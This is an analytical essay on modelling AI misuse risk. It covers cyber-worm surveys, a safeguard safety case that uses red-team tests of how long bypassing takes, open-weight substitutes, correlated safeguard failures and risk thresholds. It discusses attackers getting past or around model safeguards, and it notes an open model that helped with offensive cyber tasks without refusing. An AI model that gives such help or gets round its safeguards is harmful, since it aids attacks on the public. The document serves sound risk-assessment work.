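Halstead and Righetti find the first column implausible because it is at least ten times the historical average. The proportional increases may still be informative, but the estimates of "tens of billions of dollars" in the report's abstract start from baselines that its authors don't believe.

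The authors warn that they surveyed experts they could easily reach, some of whom had commented on drafts, and that respondents could not update their estimates after a discussion. They present the results as an order-of-magnitude guide to economic damage, excluding political and other harms. They expect AI to raise the risk for the first few weeks or months after a release, while users are still installing security updates. They are unsure whether attackers or defenders would gain more after that.

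The survey also took place before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. An earlier Claude model had produced two working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 for the same flaws. Halstead and Righetti don't think the AI scenario has occurred, because Anthropic has not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that such a version would pass their test. The median expert had not expected any AI to pass it until after 2030.

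## Safeguards as a limit on opportunity

Halstead and Righetti assumed that anyone could download their AI model and run it without safeguards, but the strongest models mostly run on their developers' computers, behind refusal training, filters and account bans. These safeguards reduce opportunity by making the AI's help slower to get, but they don't change an attacker's own skill.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how a developer could use tests of its safeguards to estimate expected harm. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

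### Measuring the barrier in time

The example concerns a hypothetical assistant that would help a novice cause large-scale harm if it answered every request. A novice here has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

The developer pays a red team, a group of testers who try to get past the safeguards. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents the whole project, and the developer records how many requests each tester gets answered over time. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards).

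AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical. For example, if testers were constantly banned, they would have little time to test anything else. The developer therefore lets testers continue, but adds a time penalty whenever their behaviour would have triggered a ban. A separate test determines the size of the penalty.

The testers are supposed to be more skilled than a typical novice, and they can work through the requests in any order. Both advantages should lead the developer to underestimate the barrier, and so to err on the side of caution.

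### From time to expected harm

Let *a* be the number of attempts per year, *D* the damage from a successful one, *f(t)* the distribution of how long people keep trying, and *p(t)* the chance of success after time *t*. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success, weighted by how many people stop at each point. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant, with the assistant but no safeguards, and with both. The assistant's uplift is the third result minus the first. (The paper's formula for the first uses the success curve for the unguarded assistant. This must be a misprint, because the uplift could then never be above zero.)

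Experts estimate the first two success curves, and the red team's results convert the second into the third:

p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q)

Here *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is the number a novice makes per day without safeguards, and *E(r)* is the time the safeguards add. If, without safeguards, a novice has a 2% chance of success after three months' work with the assistant, and the safeguards add three months, the novice reaches that 2% chance after six months.

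The table applies this to invented numbers. It assumes ten attempts a year, 1,000 deaths per success, and safeguards that double the time needed.

| Time before giving up | Share of people | Chance of success, no assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 months | 25% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 6 months | 10% | 1% | 8% | 2% |
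| 12 months | 5% | 4% | 20% | 8% |
| **Expected deaths per year** | | **30** | **230** | **60** |

The assistant adds 200 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 30 with them, so the safeguards remove 85% of the added harm. That figure depends as much on the second column as on the red team's results. Experts have to estimate how long people persist, as Righetti did for his bioterrorism model.

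The formula can also give absurd results for very strong safeguards. If they quadrupled the time needed, someone who persisted for a year would have a 2% chance of success, compared with 4% if the assistant didn't exist. Expected deaths would fall to 10, which would mean that the assistant saved lives by wasting attackers' time. This happens because Clymer and colleagues assume that novices keep making the same requests however long it takes. A real attacker could stop using the assistant, so a modeller should never let the chance of success fall below what it would be without the assistant.

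They also assume a fixed number of attempts, so their model can't show a capable assistant tempting people to start or a strong safeguard deterring them. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but say that all of them "can be made conservative". Choosing a conservative number of attempts would require knowing how many people AI might attract, which Righetti had to guess. They call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and its figures are only illustrative.

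### The same barrier for two kinds of people

A safeguard that takes two months to bypass stops someone who would give up within that time, but is only a minor obstacle to someone prepared to spend a year. Opportunity therefore depends on motive, even among equally capable people.

Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack, and each month of help from the assistant adds one percentage point to anyone's chance of success. Eighty of them are half-hearted and stop after two months. The other 20 are determined and stop after twelve. The safeguards delay the assistant's help by two months for everyone.

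| | 80 half-hearted people | 20 determined people | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected successes without safeguards | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Expected successes with safeguards | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Reduction | 100% | 17% | 50% |

The safeguards stop 80% of the people. A developer who applied that percentage to the original 4.0 successes would predict 0.8, but the true figure is 2.0. The correct overall reduction is 50%, which is still three times the reduction among the determined people, who account for most of the harm without safeguards and all of it with them. A developer could also overestimate the safeguards' effect from records of blocked requests if most of the requests came from people who would soon have given up anyway.

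If the safeguards instead doubled the time needed for every month of work, each group's expected successes would fall by half and the total would again be 2.0, but determined people would account for 1.2 of those successes instead of 2.0. Determined people lose more time to a barrier they have to overcome repeatedly than to one they overcome once. The hypothetical developer updates its models every 24 hours to fix newly found weaknesses, partly so that people have to keep finding new ways past the safeguards. A red team that stopped after its first success couldn't tell whether a barrier was one-time or recurring.

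### Switching to another model

Attackers who can't get past one assistant's safeguards may use another model. In the example with 60 expected deaths a year, they might also have access to a slightly weaker rival model with no safeguards. If the rival gives people who persist for three, six and twelve months a 1%, 5% and 14% chance of success, respectively, they all do better with it than with the guarded assistant, and expected deaths rise to 145 a year.

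The guarded assistant's uplift falls from 30 deaths to zero, because attackers would do equally well without it. Its developer could correctly report that the assistant adds no risk, even though total risk has more than doubled. Removing the safeguards would still raise expected deaths to 230, so they now save 85 lives a year instead of 170.

If the two models were equally capable, the first developer to remove its safeguards would cause all the additional harm, and the second could then remove its own without adding to it. Each developer could therefore argue that its safeguards were pointless while the other had none, even though if both kept their safeguards, they would prevent many deaths. Developers recognise this problem, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites Google DeepMind's statement that its framework protects society effectively only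 if other relevant organisations provide similar protection.

How much switching to a substitute matters depends on who can do it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long different groups would take to find an adequate substitute if a developer restricted access to a model. In its baseline, which uses assumed rates, sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average and defenders take 1.43. Under the paper's exponential distribution, 61% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute within a year. After a year, the restriction would therefore still keep the capability from a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers.

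Restriction stops nearly all opportunistic attackers because they have few other routes. Commey doesn't conclude that developers should release everything, partly for this reason and partly because nobody can undo a release. In Commey's simulations, each of the four release policies is best for some combination of inputs.

Some risk models represent the form of release with a single multiplier. Anterola and colleagues set it at 1 for an AI model the public can use through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for an AI model anyone can download. They chose these values for illustration and say evidence on the effect of release conditions is the weakest part of their risk model. A single multiplier also has the two-group problem, because it reduces harm from amateurs and professionals by the same percentage. Their more general formula partly avoids this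 by allowing a separate multiplier for each route of attack.

### Openly released weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users, ban accounts or withdraw the model. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove any built-in safeguards, but that the safeguards may still deter opportunistic attackers. This requires the model to refuse harmful requests in the first place. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped with offensive cyber tasks in government tests without refusing.

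Safeguards on closed models therefore matter most while open models are less capable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the average gap on a broader index of capabilities at four months since January 2026, compared with three months in an earlier estimate, so the narrowing in cyber doesn't seem to reflect a general trend.

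These averages conceal large differences between tasks and models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the most recent leading models, although it was newer than the two models in AISI's comparison. In biology, the gap has sometimes been very small. Zhang notes that in August 2025 OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting.

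In a risk model, the gap between open and closed models limits how long a safeguard can remain effective. Suppose new safeguards stopped all 100 people in the two-group example, who would otherwise succeed 4.0 times a year. If an equally useful open model appeared after four months, the safeguards would prevent 1.3 successful attacks in total, and if it appeared after seven months, they would prevent 2.3. Safeguards would not delay attackers who need only what open models can already do, however far those models are behind the best closed ones.

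Defenders can use the delay to prepare. In Commey's model, early access helps them only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate μ, attackers find a substitute at rate λ, and the public release comes after time τ, the probability that the defenders finish first is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Suppose defenders need six months on average, so μ is 2 per year, and λ is 0.95, as Commey assumes. The probability is 42% if the public release comes after four months and 56% if it comes after seven. A gap of a few months can therefore matter a lot, but only if defenders get access early and use it.

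Commey treats the times at which different groups find substitutes as independent. An open release breaks that assumption, because everyone gets the same substitute on the same day.

### Safeguards that fail together

Developers usually combine several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. Zhang describes the common image of stacked slices of Swiss cheese, in which a threat gets through only where the holes line up. The benefit of adding a safeguard therefore depends on whether its weaknesses differ from those of the others.

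Suppose a harmful request has to pass three safeguards, each of which lets through 10% of such requests. If the safeguards fail independently, only 0.1% of requests pass all three. Now suppose that 5% of requests exploit a weakness that all three share, and that the safeguards fail independently on the rest. Each safeguard still lets through 10% overall, but about 5% of requests pass all three, fifty times as many as before. Testing the safeguards one at a time would give the same results in both cases.

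The red team in the safety case faces most of the safeguards together, so it can discover a weakness they share. But a few testers may miss something that many users will find. If each of 10,000 users had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it, the chance that at least one of them did would be 63%. If that person shared it, everyone could use it to get past the safeguards, and the time a typical tester needed would no longer matter. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep searching throughout deployment for new weaknesses and for ones that other people have found.

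In the simulated worst case, every safeguard suddenly stops working and the assistant behaves as if it had none. Attackers partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster rate possible without safeguards. In the example, risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit because attempts take a long time. The developer has promised to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it has time to spare. The one-month figure is arbitrary, and the three-month figure comes from example inputs.

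The simulation assumes that the failure doesn't attract more attackers. In the earlier example without a rival model, losing the safeguards would raise expected deaths from 60 to 230 a year. Doubling the number of attempts with the safeguards in place would raise them to 120. If news of the failure also doubled attempts, expected deaths would reach 460. The interaction contrast is 460 − 230 − 120 + 60, or 170 deaths a year. Risk would also exceed the limit sooner, leaving the developer less time to respond.

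The developer has time to repair the safeguards only if the attacker's project is slow. An attacker who needs just a few answers and a few days could succeed before the repair, and Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem.

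## How the models differ, and where they yield no usable number

Researchers have put numbers on different parts of misuse risk, allowed for different dependences and reported their results in different units.

| Case | Factors given a number | Dependences included | Source of the inputs | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capability thresholds | Capability | None | Tests of the AI model | A category, High or Critical |
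| Laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues | Capability | None, because the trial fixed motive and opportunity | 153 novices | Ratio of success rates |
| DHS's bioterrorism event tree | 17 stages, from attempt to deaths | Later stages depend on earlier ones, but attackers' choices don't depend on the expected harm | Expert elicitation | Relative risk of 28 agents |
| Righetti's bioterrorism model | Six, four of them separately for three groups | Better odds raise attempts, and persistence raises success | Records, comparable crimes, surveys and judgement | Deaths and probability per year |
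| Forecasts by Williams and colleagues | None separately | Whatever each forecaster has in mind | 46 experts and 22 superforecasters | Probability for 2028 |
| SaferAI's cyber networks | Attackers, attempts, success and damage | AI skill can change all four, but better odds don't change attempts | Nine experts for one scenario, an AI model for the other eight | Expected dollars per year |
| Worm model by Halstead and Righetti | Two kinds of capability, willingness and damage | Willingness differs between groups but doesn't change with AI | Authors' estimates and a survey | Probability and dollars per year |
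| Safety case by Clymer and colleagues | Attempts, persistence, success and damage | Safeguards stop impatient people more than patient ones | A red team and experts | Expected harm per year |

The cases cover different harms, so nobody can use these results to rank biological attacks against cyberattacks.

### The same gain in capability

In Righetti's AI scenario, eleven times as many people can make a virus. A single-cause model, in which risk grows in proportion to capability, would therefore give eleven times the risk, while his full model gives seven times. On his central values, the risk would be about 4 times as high if AI didn't change the number of attempts, and about 29 times as high if people without a doctorate made ten times as many attempts. Capability alone could therefore overstate or understate the increase, and a capability test can't show which.

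Other cases also show a gap between capability and risk. The panel that Parry and colleagues surveyed expected a fivefold increase in novices' laboratory success to multiply outbreak risk by only 2.3. In the worm model, giving individual professionals a 25% chance of being able to do the whole job adds 20 percentage points to the yearly risk, but giving criminal teams the same chance adds less than one point. SaferAI's simulated experts expected more harm from data theft because criminals would attack more often, and a test of the odds of success per attack would miss that increase. In the safety case's invented example, safeguards prevent 85% of the deaths the assistant would otherwise add, without changing its capability. DHS scaled its risks to add up to 1, so its published results wouldn't change if AI doubled the risk from every agent.

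With a multicausal model, researchers can answer a more useful question, but with less certainty. The typical 90% range from Righetti's reviewers spanned about one order of magnitude for the number of people, two for the probability of an epidemic and three for expected deaths.

### When a number is good enough

An imprecise number can still help someone decide if it is clearly above or below the decision threshold, the level at which they would act differently. A reasonable minimum test is whether the number stays on the same side of that threshold under every plausible assumption about how capability, motive and opportunity depend on each other. A number that fails this test can't settle the decision, and one that passes may still be unusable because its inputs could be wrong for other reasons.

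Righetti compares his result with a harm threshold of $100 billion, which he attributes to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. He values a life at $8.75 million, so his estimate of 12,000 added deaths a year comes to about $105 billion, just above the threshold. His reviewers' combined estimate of 6,000 added deaths comes to about $53 billion, and the median subject-matter expert's estimate of 2,000 comes to about $18 billion, both below it.

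It also depends on how AI affects motive. The next table uses the central values of Righetti's model and changes only the attempt rate of people without a doctorate. It converts probabilities to deaths at about 1.3 million per epidemic, the rate his medians imply. The last column multiplies the loss by about four to convert medians to means.

| Effect of AI on these people's attempts | Added deaths per year | Added loss, using medians | Added loss, using means |
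|---|---|---|---|
| Halves them | 4,000 | $35 billion | $140 billion |
| No change | 7,000 | $61 billion | $250 billion |
| Doubles them (Righetti's assumption) | 13,000 | $114 billion | $450 billion |
| Raises them tenfold | 61,000 | $530 billion | $2.1 trillion |

The third row is slightly higher than Righetti's $105 billion because his figure comes from simulations. The estimate fails the test if we use medians, since the first two rows are below $100 billion and the last two are above it, but passes if we use means, which are above $100 billion in all four rows. The mean is the right choice for an expected loss. Switching from medians to means would also raise the reviewers' $53 billion to very roughly $270 billion, so they and Righetti would agree about the threshold.

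This agreement is fragile, though. Righetti's appendix contains a much lower attempt rate for people without a doctorate. With that rate, the mean added loss is about $76 billion if AI doubles their attempts and $157 billion if it raises them tenfold. These figures fall on either side of $100 billion, so the estimate again can't reliably settle a decision that depends on whether the loss exceeds that amount.

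### What OpenAI's definition covers

OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes "hundreds of billions" of dollars in economic damage. Righetti's summary puts the economic threshold at $100 billion, though he quotes the correct wording later. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, his median estimate and his reviewers' both fall below that threshold. If deaths are counted directly rather than converted to dollars, both estimates qualify as severe, because 12,000 and 6,000 deaths are both in the thousands.

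OpenAI defines severe harm by how bad an outcome is, while Righetti's figure is an average loss per year that already includes how unlikely the outcome is. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would be severe harm whether its probability was 1% a year or one in a million. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no number for what is sufficient. The $100 billion threshold is therefore Righetti's own, and OpenAI could not use its framework to determine whether the risk is acceptable, even if it accepted his estimate in full.

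A company can also have more than one definition of severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach. If $1 billion were a limit on expected yearly loss, every estimate above would exceed it, the lowest by a factor of 18. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, so the definition of severe harm may also change.

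The same poor estimate can be good enough for a different decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would halve the risk that AI adds. At $8.75 million per life, it is worth buying if AI would otherwise add more than 229 deaths a year. The lowest estimate so far is 2,000, almost nine times as many, so disagreement about motive doesn't affect the choice. This assumes that attackers can't switch to an unprotected model. Raman and colleagues advise developers to set thresholds with a margin of safety for uncertain estimates. Under the test, a margin helps if it moves the threshold out of the disputed range.

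### What more data could fix

A ranking of options, a ratio between two risks, or an upper or lower bound may still be usable when the absolute probability fails the test. The obstacles below are listed in order, from the easiest to remove with data to the one that data can't remove.

| Obstacle | Could more data remove it? | Ranking | Ratio | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured overlap of factors | Largely | If the options affect the same people | If AI helps everyone equally and attempts don't change | Yes |
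| Severity that depends on who attacks | Partly | By frequency, but not by harm | For frequency, but not for harm | Yes, but often wide |
| Too few events | Only over decades | For common kinds of attack | Only from other evidence, such as trials | Yes, for past rates |
| Shared causes | Partly | If the order is the same in calm and crisis | If AI has the same effect in calm and crisis | Yes, from the worst case |
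| Attackers who respond to the estimate | No | No | No | Only for the attacks considered |

Researchers could in principle measure the overlap between motive and capability by counting how many motivated people are capable. Suppose investigators examined the files of 50 people who had planned mass murder and found that five had relevant technical training. That would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 22%. Even this small sample would be far more informative about the overlap than a survey of thousands of virologists, few of whom would admit to murderous plans. The estimate would still be biased downward if the police mostly catch the less skilled.

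Without such a count, the Fréchet bounds still limit the overlap to the size of the smaller group. Some ratios of risk with AI to risk without it can also be calculated. If AI triples everyone's chance of success and changes nothing else, the risk triples whatever the overlap was. If AI helps only novices, the ratio depends on how much of the risk came from novices before AI.

**Severity.** Most of the models use the same damage estimate for every attacker. Suppose professionals carry out one attack per century that kills a million people, and novices carry out nine that kill 10,000 each. Expected deaths are 10,900 a year, and the average attack kills 109,000. If AI triples the number of novice attacks, expected deaths rise by 1,800 a year, or 17%. A modeller who applied the average to the new attacks would predict a rise of 19,600 a year, or 180%. A modeller who knew only that each new attack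 would kill between 10,000 and a million people could put the rise between 1,800 and 180,000 a year. That range is correct but too wide for most decisions.

Righetti uses the same number of deaths per epidemic and the same chance of escalation for all three groups. He suggests later work could estimate deaths separately for each group. His median expert and median superforecaster both thought the chance of escalation varied between groups. Asking for separate estimates would be easy, but the answers would rely on judgement because no such epidemic has happened.

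There have been too few events to estimate the rate precisely. If the rate of an event is constant and nobody has seen one in *n* years, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n* per year. Eighty years without a deliberate epidemic would put that limit at roughly 3.7% a year. Righetti's 0.15% a year fits this record, but so would a rate twenty times as high. The limit is also a poor guide to the future if AI has changed the rate.

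Even two events leave the rate uncertain by a factor of thirty. Two worms in about 16 years give a 95% interval of 0.015 to 0.45 worms a year. The 4% annual probability implied by Halstead and Righetti's estimates is well inside that interval, and the 38% implied by their median expert's estimates is just outside it. Righetti rates the evidence as strong for the number of potential actors and for the severity of epidemics, but weak for laboratory success, attempts and escalation. Trials could improve the estimate of laboratory success within a year or two.

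**Shared causes.** A war or a political crisis can at the same time make more people want to attack, give them better resources and distract the police. Suppose that one year in ten is a crisis year, in which attempts are five times as frequent, the chance of success is three times as high and the chance that nobody intervenes is twice as high. The risk in a crisis year is then 30 times that in a calm year, and the average over all years is 3.9 times the calm level. Multiplying the averages of the three factors instead gives 1.4 × 1.2 × 1.1, or about 1.8 times the calm level, which understates the average risk by more than half.

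If AI doubles the chance of success in calm and crisis alike, the risk doubles whichever calculation is right. But if AI helps most when institutions are already failing, even the ratio of risk with AI to risk without it depends on how often crises occur. Data from calm years won't show this larger effect, and crises may have too little in common for data from one to apply to another.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, identify five conditions that recur across the routes by which smaller wars could lead to a catastrophe, including the spread of AI capabilities and the erosion of norms. They don't model interactions between these routes, and point out that their total could therefore be too low, if the routes reinforce one another, or too high, since a cause that appears in several routes may be counted more than once.

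More data doesn't help if attackers respond to an estimate by avoiding whatever it ranks as most likely, because they then no longer behave as the data describe. A worst-case bound still holds, but only for the attacks the analyst considered.

Defenders respond to estimates as well. If a company responds to a forecast of 1% by adding safeguards that halve the risk, the forecast will look too high even if it was right about the risk without them. A modeller can avoid this by stating that an estimate assumes no response, as Righetti does when he labels his AI scenario "pre-mitigation".

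### Bounds and named scenarios

An analyst can report bounds without assuming anything about dependence, but the resulting range is wide. In the earlier population of a million people, the overlap could be anything from 0 to 10. Because the lower bound is often zero, bounds can show that a risk is too small to worry about but can rarely show that it is large.

Assuming only the direction of the dependence between capability and motive narrows the range. If the two were independent, the expected overlap would be 0.1 people. If capable people are at least as likely as others to be motivated, the overlap is between 0.1 and 10. If they are no more likely, it is between 0 and 0.1. Amodei and Righetti lean in opposite directions, though experts may find it easier to agree on a direction than on a number.

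The analyst can also calculate the result under several named assumptions, as in the table with four effects on attempts. Righetti concludes that the added loss in his AI scenario is between $10 billion and $1 trillion a year. That range combines uncertainty about motive, skill and the severity of epidemics, so readers can't tell which assumptions lead to the high end. If the assumptions are named, readers can see that a tenfold rise in attempts is enough to get halfway to the high end. They still can't tell how likely that rise is, and many will treat the middle row of the table as the forecast.

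### Words instead of numbers

Intelligence agencies often express probabilities in standard phrases, such as "likely" or "a realistic possibility", each tied to a numerical range. Kempkey and colleagues use the British government's set of phrases to assess how smaller wars could increase the harm from catastrophic terrorism as AI improves. They split expected harm into attempt rate, success rate and severity, judge whether each would rise, and state how confident they are.

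| Route | Attempts | Success | Severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters take skills from war zones elsewhere | Unlikely to rise | Likely to rise | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps to plan attacks | Likely to rise | Likely to rise | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps groups to coordinate | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Lowest |

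Stating confidence separately is useful because it distinguishes a judgement based on cases from a guess. For the first route, Kempkey and colleagues cite drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. They add that the skills that have spread so far are human ones, not knowledge of AI. For the third route, they have no precedent. They don't assign parameters to the risk of losing control of AI systems, because they think doing so would create false precision.

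The phrases describe only the direction of a change. Kempkey and colleagues warn that "likely to rise" could mean a 5% increase or a tenfold one. The British scale was designed for events that either happen or don't. Kempkey and colleagues also assume that the groups in question get access to capable AI. A reader can use the table to choose which factor to investigate first, but can't compare its entries with $100 billion or any other level of harm.

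A risk matrix is more precise than a verbal estimate but less precise than a numerical one. Touzet and colleagues give the example of the UK's *National Risk Register*, which places threats such as pandemics and cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact. Righetti puts his own estimates on a similar grid and finds that AI would move lone-attacker epidemics into a more worrying category. Broad categories can hide disagreements that make no practical difference. But someone still has to combine the factors to place a threat on the grid, so a mistake about how those factors depend on each other can put the threat in the wrong cell, where the mistake won't be visible.

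### Stories priced by underwriters

All these substitutes assume that somebody has thought of the attack. *Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter and colleagues, starts with attacks that nobody has thought of. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those known to God alone. An analyst who relies on history covers only the first group. Carpenter and colleagues call this the Lucretius problem, the tendency to believe that nothing can be worse than the worst that has happened.

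They propose a repeating procedure. An agency, which could be an insurer, a charity or part of a government, writes a detailed story of one catastrophe. It sends the story to insurance underwriters, who estimate the catastrophe's probability over a given period and the losses it would cause. The underwriters also update their estimates for events that have occurred. The agency combines the answers into a revised estimate of the risk, publishes it with the story, and then writes a new story. Each round moves a catastrophe from the unimagined group to the imagined one.

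The procedure has a partial precedent. The US government's terrorism insurance programme has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary attack with radioactive material at a stated time and street corner in Atlanta. That exercise was mainly about losses, but for AI misuse underwriters would also have to supply probabilities, which is harder.

The mathematics comes from insurance. In the simplest version, the total loss over a period of length *t* is

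X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes and each Z is the loss from one of them. The expected loss per year is the yearly rate of catastrophes multiplied by the average loss. Suppose underwriters give one story a 0.1% chance per year and a loss of $500 billion, and another a 1% chance and a loss of $20 billion. The expected losses are $500 million and $200 million, or $700 million together. If neither has ever happened, an estimate based only on history would be zero.

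Expected losses can be added even if the two catastrophes have a common cause, as long as the stories don't describe the same event twice. The chance of both happening in one year depends on the common cause, and an insurer that could survive one but not both would need to know that chance. If the underwriters' estimates are right, the sum is a lower bound on the total expected loss, since catastrophes nobody has imagined can only add to it.

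A detailed story helps account for dependence because it specifies the attacker's identity, capability, motive and means of access. The underwriter can judge that combination as a whole instead of multiplying separate averages. The underwriter can also estimate the loss for that particular attacker, whereas the simplest version of the formula assumes that the size of a loss is independent of the number of catastrophes. That assumption fails if AI brings in many less skilled attackers, unless the agency puts them in a separate category.

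Detail can also mislead, because each added fact makes a story less probable, yet people often judge a vivid, specific account to be more likely than a vaguer one that covers it. Carpenter and colleagues expect structured stories to restrain excessive pessimism by limiting the probability that analysts give to implausible events. That may work with experienced underwriters, but the stories could make a frightened public more pessimistic. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the people who write the stories independent of those who price them, which should at least stop writers from judging the plausibility of their own plots. The underwriters would still have no record of AI-assisted catastrophes to learn from.

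### The decision comes anyway

A developer with a finished model has to release it, restrict it or hold it back, and waiting for better evidence is one of those choices. Each choice implies an estimate of the risk, even if the developer refuses to make one. A company that declined to buy the $1 billion safeguard because of its price would be acting as if AI added fewer than 229 deaths a year. Raman and colleagues make a similar point about capability thresholds, which can contain an unstated judgement about acceptable risk.

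Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed safety requirements. They recommend the same for AI, but acknowledge that developers understand their models too poorly to offer firm guarantees. For now, AI risk assessment therefore relies heavily on uncertain estimates.

Righetti argues that a simple model at least makes its assumptions visible. His own paper supports this, because readers can find the error in his rate for assassination plots, correct it and see how much the answer changes. Readers couldn't do this with the constant that DHS kept secret, or with a forecaster's intuition.

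An explicit number can also mislead people in ways that an admission of ignorance wouldn't. Righetti's estimates, for example, may have anchored his reviewers. Readers may remember "$100 billion" and forget that the range ran from $10 billion to $1 trillion, or that the comparison with OpenAI's definition doesn't hold. A poor number is better than a hidden one if its author publishes its assumptions and states which decisions it is too uncertain to settle. A figure of 1% a year quoted without the attempt rate behind it may be worse than no figure.
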